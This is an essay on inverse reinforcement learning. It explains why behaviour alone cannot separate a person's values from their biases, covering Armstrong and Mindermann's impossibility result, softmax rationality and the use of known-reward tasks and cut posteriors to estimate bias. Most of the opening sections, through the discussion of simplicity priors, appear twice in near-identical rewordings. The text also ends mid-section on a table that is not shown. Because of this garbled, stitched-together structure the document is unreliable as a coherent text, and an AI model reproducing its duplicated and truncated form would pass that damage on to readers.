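# Separating values from biases with known-reward tasks and varied environments

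## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring the goals of a person or machine from a record of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the goal as a numerical score, and an algorithm uses trial and error to find behaviour that scores well. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the score, so the observer starts from the behaviour and looks for a score that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. Economists had been working on a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters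 to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

A driver who takes the slower of two roads may like the view, or may not know that the other road is faster. The trip record looks the same in both cases, but a helpful route planner should suggest the scenic road to the first driver and the faster road to the second. Behaviour reflects both what people want and how well they pursue it, and it is hard to tell how much of it is due to each.

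### Rewards, planners and policies

The *demonstrator* is the person or agent the observer watches. An *environment* consists of the states the demonstrator can be in, the actions available to them, and the *dynamics*, which are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The *reward*, which is not part of the environment, is a number for each state and action that represents how much the demonstrator values taking that action in that state. A *policy* is the probability of each action in each state. The *planner* is the rule by which the demonstrator turns an environment and a reward into a policy, and it includes any forgetfulness, false beliefs or short-sightedness.

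To get back from policy to reward, the observer has to undo the planner, and for that needs some idea of what the planner is. The commonest assumption is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It starts from the value Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, T gives the dynamics, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of acting optimally from the next state. The *discount factor* γ is the weight per time step on future reward, which economists often write as β. A softmax demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where the *rationality parameter* β sets how sharply choices follow differences in value. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows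 it picks the best action nearly every time. A negative β means the demonstrator favours worse actions. Many papers use 1/β instead and call it the temperature.

Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. They assume that a person always chooses the option with the highest reward, but that part of this reward is a passing taste the observer cannot see. If these hidden tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, the observer sees softmax choice, as Rawat and Rust explain. So one field can treat the variation in a person's choices as error while the other treats it as part of the reward, even though the data are the same.

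### A choice of 73 to 27

The smallest possible environment has one state and two actions, A and B, with nothing to follow. A person picks A 73% of the time. Under softmax choice the log-odds of picking A (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal β times the reward gap:

log(0.73 / 0.27) = β × (r(A) − r(B)) ≈ 1

The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the product of the reward gap and β. A reward gap of 1 with β = 1 gives 73%. A gap of 2 with β = 0.5 gives the same probability, but describes a person who cares twice as much and chooses half as sharply. A gap of −1 with β = −1 also gives 73%, but describes a person who prefers B and tends to choose against their own preference. Observing the same choice another ten thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the probability, but no evidence for one of these explanations over the others.

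A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions, up to some named ambiguity such as an added constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why better statistical methods cannot help when a quantity is not identifiable. If two rewards lead to the same policy, they lead to the same distribution of data, and an estimator has only the data to work with. In the example, the product of β and the gap is identifiable, but neither factor is. The levels of r(A) and r(B) are not identifiable either, since adding 5 to both leaves the gap unchanged, but that ambiguity is harmless because no choice between A and B depends on it.

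Getting the scale of rewards wrong can lead to wrong decisions. *Blind Inverse Game Theory (2025)* describes this confusion of scale for players in competitive games. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged, so an analyst who assumes the wrong temperature recovers rewards of the wrong size. For the person choosing between A and B, A is better whether the gap is 1 or 2. But if getting A means giving up something else worth 1.5 units, the person should choose A only if the gap is 2.

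The negative gap is worse, because an assistant that believed it would give the person B. Nearly everyone rules it out by requiring β to be positive. That is sensible for most choices by most people, but it is an assumption the analyst makes about the person and does not come from the 73%.

Longer tasks add more unknowns than evidence. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free parameters and a reward function has |S||A|, so even an observer who knows β exactly can confuse immediate reward with future reward.

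### Mistakes that are not noise

So far, we have treated mistakes as random slips whose size β measures. People also err in consistent directions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes only noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the wrong bias can do worse. For example, an assistant that assumes the student is strongly drawn to immediate pleasures would infer that the student enjoys working late nights for their own sake, and might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

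Fitting β to the person's behaviour does not reliably repair this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated demonstrators with known biases and fitted β to their behaviour. No reward gave a good fit for some optimistic demonstrators, though a softmax model fitted some short-sighted ones well. In some settings in both groups, every candidate reward fitted about equally well, so the fit could not identify the true one.

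Instead of assuming a planner, one could estimate it together with the reward. Enough data might make it possible to distinguish the two.

### Any reward fits any policy

Behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes, and this can be proved in one line. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018) assumes that the observer already knows the environment and the demonstrator's complete policy, so further observation would add nothing. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. For simplicity, the policy π specifies one action in each state. A planner p is any function that takes a reward R and returns a policy, and a planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

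Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The second half of the theorem is that for any planner, and any policy that planner can produce, some reward leads the planner to produce it. Behaviour therefore puts no restriction on the reward and almost none on the planner.

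Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much harm an assistant could do by acting on the wrong reward. The regret of a policy is the best achievable value under the true reward minus the value the policy actually gets. For any policy the assistant might follow, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward. To see why, let R be the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst achievable values. The policy's regret under R is the distance from its value to the best value, and its regret under −R is the distance from its value to the worst. These distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. An assistant that cannot rule out either R or −R therefore has no policy that is safe under both.

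Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The problem also arises in Bayesian inference. To compute how probable a policy is given a reward, an analyst must average over planners, which requires a prior probability for each planner. Without these priors, the likelihood is undefined and the analyst cannot apply Bayes' rule.

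### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

This result holds even when the analyst prefers simple explanations to contrived ones. That preference usually rules out results that rely on something like a planner that ignores its reward, which seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They give three *degenerate* planner-reward pairs that are compatible with any policy. The table applies them to the graduate student.

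| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | Zero everywhere | The student wants nothing and acts as they do regardless |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | The student wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do, the missed deadline included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | The student hates everything they do and always picks what they hate most |

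None of these pairs is a sane account of anybody, but they are all short. One instruction produces the policy from the shortest compatible pair, sane or not, by applying its planner to its reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into any row of the table. They can wrap the policy in a function that ignores its input and attach a zero reward, or they can define a reward that checks whether an action matches the policy and attach a planner that maximises it. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most a small constant, the length of those few instructions.

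A fourth pair is a more serious problem because it keeps all the structure of a sensible explanation. The planner −p does with R what p would do with −R. If (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, then so is (−p, −R), since the two minus signs cancel. The two pairs differ in length by at most a constant. If the right account is that the student wants to finish on time and plans badly, there is an equally compact account in which the student wants to miss the deadline and is bad at missing it. Assuming that the student plans in the same way on every task does not rule out the negated pair either because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a person who maximises a reward in every environment also minimises its negative in every environment.

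Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour can even lead to the wrong reward. A person who walks straight to a café may be maximising a reward equal to minus their distance from it, or minimising a reward equal to that distance. The second description is shorter by one minus sign, but an assistant that tried to maximise the second reward would steer the person away from the café.

Armstrong and Mindermann also try other measures of simplicity. Penalising running time as well as program length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Nor does it exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the inputs to planners are changed slightly. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, since the greedy planner is trivial and zero is the simplest reward. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex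 would exclude all three degenerate pairs in the table, but one can then build a hybrid that behaves like one degenerate pair in half the states and like another in the rest.

These results hold for programming languages in which the basic steps (apply a planner, flip a sign, find a maximum) are short to write. They need some condition like this because one can always invent a language in which the preferred answer is written as the single character "0". I don't think this is a serious gap, since any language people would actually use meets the condition.

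## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for working out what a person or a machine wants from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the goal as a numerical score, and an algorithm finds behaviour that scores well by trial and error. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the score, so inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a score that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. Economists had been working on a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a model of route preferences with 360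 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

A driver who takes the slower of two roads may like the view, or may not know that the other road is faster. The trip record looks the same in both cases, but a helpful route planner should suggest the scenic road to the first driver and the fast road to the second. Behaviour reflects both what people want and how well they pursue it, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

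### Rewards, planners and policies

The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose behaviour the observer watches. An *environment* consists of the states the demonstrator can be in, the actions available to them, and the *dynamics*, which are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The *reward*, which is not part of the environment, is a number for each state and action that represents how much the demonstrator values that combination. A *policy* gives the probability that the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The *planner* is the rule by which the demonstrator turns an environment and a reward into a policy. Forgetfulness, false beliefs and short-sightedness are all part of the planner.

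To get back from policy to reward, the observer has to undo the planner, and for that needs some idea of what the planner is. The commonest assumption is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It starts from the value Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, T gives the dynamics, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. So Q is the immediate reward plus the value of the best that can follow, with the latter multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, the weight per time step on future reward. A softmax demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). The *rationality parameter* β sets how sharply choices follow differences in value, though economists often use β for the discount factor instead. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks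 at random, and as β grows it picks the best action nearly every time. A negative β means the demonstrator favours worse options. Many papers use the inverse, 1/β, and call it the temperature.

Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person always takes the best option, but that an option's value depends partly on passing tastes the observer cannot see. If those tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, the observer sees softmax choice, as Rawat and Rust explain. So one field can treat the variation in a person's choices as error and the other can treat it as part of the reward, even though the data are identical.

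### A choice of 73 to 27

The smallest useful environment has one state and two actions, A and B, with nothing to follow. A person picks A 73% of the time. Under softmax choice the log-odds of picking A (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal β times the reward gap:

log(0.73 / 0.27) = β × (r(A) − r(B)) ≈ 1

The probability of choosing A depends only on the product of β and the reward gap between A and B. A gap of 1 with β = 1 gives 73%. A gap of 2 with β = 0.5 also gives 73%, and describes a person who cares twice as much and chooses half as sharply. So does a gap of −1 with β = −1, which describes a person who would rather have B but tends to choose against their own wishes. Watching the same choice another ten thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but would not help distinguish the three explanations.

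A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions, up to some named ambiguity such as an added constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same distribution of data, so no statistical method can tell them apart from that data. In the example, the product of β and the gap is identifiable, but neither factor is identifiable on its own. The levels of r(A) and r(B) are not identifiable either, since adding 5 to both does not change the behaviour, but no choice between A and B depends on them.

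Confusion about the scale of rewards can lead to wrong conclusions about which trade-offs a person should make. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this confusion for players in competitive games, where multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged, so an analyst who assumes the wrong temperature recovers rewards of the wrong size. For the person choosing between A and B, A is better whether the gap in reward is 1 or 2. But if getting A also means giving up something else worth 1.5 units, the person should choose A only if the gap is 2.

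The negative gap is worse, because an assistant that relied on it would give the person B. Analysts usually rule it out by requiring β to be positive. That is sensible for most choices by most people, but it is the analyst's assumption about the person and does not come from the 73% figure.

In longer tasks, the number of unknowns grows faster than the evidence. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free parameters and a reward function has |S||A|, so even an observer who knows β exactly can confuse immediate reward with later reward.

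### Mistakes that are not noise

A single β treats mistakes as random, but people also err in consistent directions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes only noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. An observer who thinks the student is strongly drawn to immediate pleasures would conclude that the student enjoys the late nights for their own sake, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

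Fitting β to the person's behaviour does not reliably fix this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated demonstrators with known biases and then fitted β to their behaviour. For some optimistic demonstrators, no reward gave a good fit. For some short-sighted ones, a softmax model with the true reward came close to their behaviour. But in both groups there were settings where every candidate reward fitted about equally well, so the true one did not stand out.

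One could estimate the planner together with the reward instead of assuming a planner. With enough data, it might be possible to distinguish the two.

### Any reward fits any policy

Behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes, and the proof takes one line. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018) assumes that the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's complete policy, so further watching would reveal nothing new. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. For simplicity, the policy π names one action in each state. A planner p is any function that takes a reward R and returns a policy, and a planner-reward pair is *compatible* with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

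Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever reward it receives. The theorem also states that for any planner, and any policy it can produce, there is a reward that leads it to produce that policy. Behaviour therefore puts no restriction on the reward and very little on the planner, which only has to be able to produce the observed policy.

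An assistant that acts on the wrong reward can do a great deal of harm, and Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on this harm from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. A policy's regret is the best achievable value under the true reward minus the value the policy gets. For any policy the assistant might follow, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and reward. To see why, take the reward R with the widest spread between its best and worst achievable values. The policy's regret under R is its distance from the top of that spread, and its regret under −R is its distance from the bottom. The two distances add up to the whole spread, which is the largest possible regret, so at least one of them must be half of it or more.

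Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The problem also arises in Bayesian inference. To compute the probability of a policy given a reward, an analyst must average over planners, which requires a prior probability for each planner. Without these priors, the likelihood is undefined and the analyst cannot apply Bayes' rule.

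### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The impossibility result holds even when the analyst prefers simple explanations to contrived ones, although a planner that ignores its reward looks contrived and this preference usually eliminates such results. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They give three *degenerate* pairs that are compatible with any policy. The table applies them to the graduate student.

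| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | Zero everywhere | The student wants nothing and acts as they do regardless |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The student wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do, missed deadline included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The student dislikes everything they do and always picks what they dislike most |

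None of these pairs is a sensible account of anyone, but they are all short. Given the shortest compatible pair, one instruction produces the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into any pair in the table. For example, they can wrap the policy in a function that ignores its input and attach a zero reward, or write a reward that checks whether an action matches the policy and attach a planner that maximises reward. So each degenerate pair is longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most a small constant, the length of these added instructions.

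Flipping the sign of the reward in a sensible explanation creates a more serious problem, because the flipped explanation keeps all the original structure. For a planner p and a reward R, −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, then so is (−p, −R), since the two minus signs cancel, and the description lengths of the two pairs differ by at most a constant. If the student actually wants to finish on time and plans badly, an equally compact explanation is that the student wants to miss the deadline and plans in a way that works against that wish. Assuming that the student plans in the same way on every task does not rule out the second explanation, as Shah and colleagues point out, because someone who maximises a reward in every environment also minimises its negative in every environment.

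Preferring the simpler explanation can even lead to the wrong reward. A person who walks straight to a café may be maximising a reward equal to minus their distance from it, or minimising a reward equal to that distance. The second description is shorter by one minus sign, but an assistant that maximised that reward would lead the person away from the café.

Armstrong and Mindermann also try other measures. Penalising running time as well as program length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Nor does it exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if what planners take as input is changed. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not help because the greedy planner is trivial, and limiting only the reward's complexity does not help because zero is the simplest reward. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude every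 row of the table, but a hybrid that follows one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest can still meet this requirement.

All this holds for programming languages in which the basic steps (apply a planner, flip a sign, find a maximum) take little code. Ordinary languages easily meet this condition, but some such condition is unavoidable because one can always invent a language in which the preferred answer is written as the single character "0".

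### The part without a proof

Absurd pairs are therefore close to the minimum length. Simplicity favours them only if the sensible pair is well above that minimum, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. This would be hard to prove, because by "sensible" they mean matching human judgement about what is rational, and defining that formally would come close to solving the whole problem.

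They argue partly from how much detail a sensible pair of planner and reward must include. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full account of the planner must include how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People have also searched for a very long time for a simple recipe that turns behaviour into values, and have not found one.

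The point about detail is weaker than it looks. A human policy is itself enormously complex, and every compatible pair has to reproduce it, so the point depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program for the policy. If human behaviour really does come from something like goals and a flawed planner, the shortest program might use exactly those parts, and the degenerate pairs, which must generate the policy first, would be slightly longer. Even a small difference can be enough, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. Disagreement is more direct evidence. If two people can agree on everything the student will do and still differ over which parts were mistakes, then the policy doesn't determine which parts were mistakes, and somebody has to supply that judgment.

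The sign flip does not depend on a conjecture, because it works however complex the sensible pair is. It is also the easiest problem to fix, because assuming that people mostly try to get what they want is enough to exclude it. People disagree about how much a few such assumptions would solve. In a comment on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, one reader objected that they had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and that this was reason enough to discard the perverse rewards. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints exclude many rewards but denied that they leave a safe one. In his view, so many simple but wrong candidates remain that excluding them all amounts to specifying the right reward by hand.

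### What has to come from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, that observation cannot supply. They do not think the problem is hopeless, because people routinely judge one another's aims and errors and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

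An assistant that only predicts what people will do can imitate them, but doing better than them requires knowing which parts of their behaviour to leave out, and more accurate predictions don't help with that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and still sees no general way to work out what the person wants. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, see two practical ways forward: assume how rewards turn into behaviour, or learn it from behaviour whose rewards are already known.

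An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann uses a poker hand to suggest what further evidence might look like. Alice holds a full house. Only one hand could beat her, and Bob has been betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and both explain the call. In practice, one would watch Alice on another night when she knew Bob's hand, though interpreting that behaviour would also require assumptions.

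Researchers have looked for the missing information in three places. The first is the *known-reward task*, in which the observer knows what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. If A is worth exactly 1 unit more than B to someone who picks A 73% of the time, then β is 1. The observer can use that estimate on a *target task*, whose reward is unknown, provided there is *transfer*, meaning that the estimate from one task holds on the other. The second is variation in the environment, where the same person with the same reward faces different dynamics or options. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that more environments may not be enough to separate values from biases, and later theorems that seem to contradict them assume more about the planner. The third is structure shared between people. If members of a group have the same bias but want different things, all their choices are evidence about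 that bias, and if they want the same thing, differences in their behaviour are evidence of differences in how they plan.

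## Estimating a person's bias on tasks with a known reward

If one button pays 2 tokens more than another, a person who understands this and wants tokens makes a mistake when they press the lower-paying button. The share of presses that are mistakes measures how error-prone the person is, and an observer can use it to interpret the person's choices on a target task.

### The two stages

The observer chooses a known-reward task, fixes its reward r₁ and records the person's choices, D₁. Let b stand for whatever the observer wants to learn about the planner. It may be only the rationality parameter β, or it may include a planning horizon or a false belief. Each value of b gives a policy π, and the probability of the recorded choices under that policy is the likelihood

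L₁(b) = Π π(a | s; r₁, b)

where the product runs over the choices in D₁. The observer knows r₁, so b is the only unknown. The observer can take the value b̂ with the highest likelihood, or start from a prior p(b) and compute a posterior p(b | D₁), the probability of each value of b after seeing the choices, which is proportional to p(b) L₁(b).

On the target task the observer records further choices, D₂, and their likelihood has two unknowns:

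L₂(r, b) = Π π(a | s; r, b)

The simplest approach is to set b to b̂ and find the reward that best explains D₂. The observer can instead use the whole posterior p(b | D₁) as the prior for b on the target task, so that the reward estimate reflects uncertainty about the bias.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* used a simple method. The researchers asked for five responses under each of four known rewards, fitted β to them, and held it fixed while inferring a new reward from five more responses. Shah and colleagues used the same two stages but trained a neural network to model the whole planner.

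Using several known rewards also rules out some of the degenerate planners from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If the observer swaps the payments on the two buttons, a planner that ignores its reward keeps pressing the same button, while a planner with a negative β mostly presses the one that pays less. The observer can therefore use the person's choices to reject both planners on the known-reward task. That rejection carries over to the target task only if the person plans the same way there. Shah and colleagues call that assumption very strong, because people may have special rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

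### The procedure in tokens

Suppose the person presses the better button in 146 of 200 trials, or 73% of the time. The log-odds are about 1, and dividing by the gap of 2 tokens gives a β of about 0.5 per token. Because the observer set the known gap in tokens, any reward inferred with this β is also in tokens.

On the target task, the person chooses A over B 82% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives a gap of 3 tokens between A and B.

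The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of log-odds estimated from n choices is 1/√(n p (1 − p)). With n = 200 and p = 0.73 this is about 0.16, and dividing by the gap of 2 gives a standard error of 0.08 for β. That is 16% of β, so the target gap also has an error of about 16%, or 0.48 tokens. If the 82% also comes from 200 choices, its sampling error adds 0.37 tokens, and the two combine to √(0.48² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.6. Collecting more target choices can shrink the 0.37 towards zero but does not reduce the 0.48. The uncertainty is also lopsided, because β values two standard errors below and above 0.5 (0.34 and 0.66) give gaps of 4.4 and 2.3 tokens.

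These figures assume that β is the same on both tasks. If the person were less careful on the target task, with β = 0.25, the gap would be 6 tokens. The observer couldn't detect this from the choices, because the person would still choose A 82% of the time. Even within one task, a single β averages over choices of differing difficulty. Developers who train language models on people's comparisons of answers usually keep β fixed across comparisons, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each comparison.

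When β is uncertain, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends erring on the low side, because a high β makes the observer take slips too seriously. Suppose A is worth 3 tokens more than B and the person picks B once. Under the true reward, that slip has a probability of 18% at β = 0.5 but only 0.25% at β = 2, so an observer who assumes β = 2 nearly rules out the true reward after one slip. A low β makes the observer hedge, and if the person never errs, the true reward still fits as well as any other. This advice is good for working out which option a person prefers but less good for trade-offs, because an observer who assumes β is 0.25 when it is 0.5 would give up 5 tokens to get the person an A that is worth only 3 more than B.

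### Fitting both tasks at once

Many statisticians would object to splitting the work into two stages, since the target choices might also hold evidence about the bias. A joint fit uses everything:

p(b, r | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(b) p(r) L₁(b) L₂(r, b)

If both models are right, this is the best use of the data. To see what it does to the bias estimate, average over the possible target rewards:

p(b | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(b | D₁) × ∫ L₂(r, b) p(r) dr

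The first factor is the result from the known-reward task. The second, which Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) call feedback in *Better together?*, is the probability of the target choices for a given b, averaged over the rewards the target model allows. If those rewards leave out the true one, some other value of b may make up for the omission, and the joint fit will move towards that value.

In the token example, if the target model allows any gap, the best joint fit is still β = 0.5 with a gap of 3, because some gap gives 82% whatever β is. But suppose the analyst's software caps rewards so that no gap can exceed 2 tokens, and that there are 2,000 target choices. The best available gap is then 2, the same as on the known-reward task, so the software in effect pools all the choices. The person took the better option in 1,786 of 2,200 choices, or 81%, which gives β = 0.73 with a standard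 error of about 0.03. The true value of 0.5 is far outside that margin. If the analyst then used 0.73 for another pair of options whose true gap is 1 token, the estimated gap would be 0.7.

The error grows with the amount of target data. With 200 target choices instead of 2,000, the joint estimate would be 0.62. A prior that treats large gaps as unlikely acts like a cap, but less strictly.

Jacob and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an example from earlier work on biased measurements. An analyst has 100 trusted measurements of a quantity whose true value is 0, and 1,000 measurements from an instrument that reads 1 too high. The analyst expects the instrument's bias to be small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A bias of 1 is very unlikely under that assumption, so the joint fit estimates the quantity at about 0.5. The fit then predicts the trusted measurements worse than the prior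 did before the analyst had any data.

### Blocking the feedback

The remedy is to drop the feedback factor. Tan, Nott and Frazier (2025), in *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models*, give the standard definition of the resulting *cut posterior*, which in the notation used here is

p_cut(b, r) = p(b | D₁) × p(r | b, D₂)

To compute it, the analyst draws a value of b from the posterior for the known-reward task, infers the target reward as if that value were correct, and repeats this many times. The target choices never alter the estimate of b. The spread of the inferred rewards includes the uncertainty in b, which plugging in b̂ would leave out. In the token example, most draws give gaps between 2.3 and 4.4 tokens.

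Cutting does not correct a wrong target model. With the cap in place, the cut estimate is β = 0.5 and a gap of 2, which is still the wrong gap. But these values predict that the person will choose A 73% of the time, and the person chose it 82% of the time in 2,000 trials. Sampling error can't explain a nine-point difference in a sample that large, so the analyst has a reason to question the cap. The joint fit would have predicted 81% on the target task and hidden most of the problem.

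If the target choices do hold information about the bias, cutting discards it. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes cutting as accepting more variance in exchange for less bias in the estimates. The joint fit can also predict target behaviour better, as it did for the biased instrument's readings in the example from Jacob and colleagues. They still prefer the cut version for interpreting parameters, because a parameter can change its meaning in a joint fit with a wrong model. Interpretation should also take priority when separating values from biases. An analyst who divides by β to find out what someone values needs β to measure that person's errors, whereas any β that predicts well is enough for predicting the next choice.

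*Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) uses a setting between 0 and 1 to move gradually from the cut posterior to the full one, so analysts can choose a compromise between them. Tan and colleagues cite results that such a compromise is optimal when the model is only mildly wrong. They also show that cutting gives no protection against a bad prior on the trusted parameter itself. With a cut, the target data cannot correct a mistake made in the first stage, such as assuming a "known" reward that the person was not pursuing.

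### Making a reward known

The best-developed way to fix a reward is to pay participants. The economist Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called the idea induced value. In a typical market experiment, the experimenter promises a buyer $3 for a token that is otherwise worthless. If the buyer gets it for $2.40, they keep 60 cents. The promise gives the token its value, much as a company's shares have value because of the rights that come with them.

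The theory assumes that a person given a costless choice between two options that differ only in how much they pay will take the one that pays more. Smith (1980) calls this assumption nonsatiation in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*. The experimenter does not need to know how much the person enjoys money. If a buyer receives R(q) for q units and pays a price p for each, any buyer who prefers more money to less will want the quantity that maximises R(q) − pq, however quickly they come to enjoy extra money less.

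That guarantees the order of the options, which is enough to identify mistaken presses. Estimating β also requires the size of the gap between their rewards, which the formula uses. If the person values the second token less than the first, a gap of 2 tokens is less than twice a gap of 1. The difference is probably slight over a few tokens, and the observer can test for it by varying the gap. With β = 0.5, a person should press the better button 62% of the time for a gap of 1 token, 73% for 2 and 88% for 4. A different pattern means that the reward scale or the softmax model is wrong.

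Instead of paying people, an experimenter can more cheaply instruct them to reach the red square or land a spacecraft between two flags, and treat success as the reward. Smith thought that asking subjects to act as if imaginary profits were real could be informative, but expected the results to depend more on who the experimenter and subjects were and how complex the task was. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* acknowledges that its method assumes the experimenter can "incept" a reward into someone's head, which may be difficult in some settings.

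The rules of a game specify a reward. Rawat and Rust note that chess gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An observer can therefore use records of existing games instead of running an experiment. But the rules don't determine how much a player cares about winning. A grandmaster playing a young child, for example, may be trying to lose, and an observer who assumed the official reward would wrongly attribute the deliberate blunders to a low β.

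### Private motives

Smith recognised this general problem in his second principle. Besides the payment, people attach value, positive or negative, to the process of deciding, to the outcome for its own sake, and to what others receive. The experimenter controls the payment but does not observe these private values, so the net reward is strictly indeterminate, and treating it as known requires an assumption about the person. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, lists adequate payoffs and clear instructions among the auxiliary assumptions behind every experimental result.

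If a private motive adds m tokens to a stated gap of d, the person responds to d + m while the observer divides by d. The observer's estimate is then the true β multiplied by (d + m)/d. The table shows what the same observations, 73% on a 2-token gap and 82% on the target task, would mean for four people. It assumes the private motive, or the boredom, is absent on the target task.

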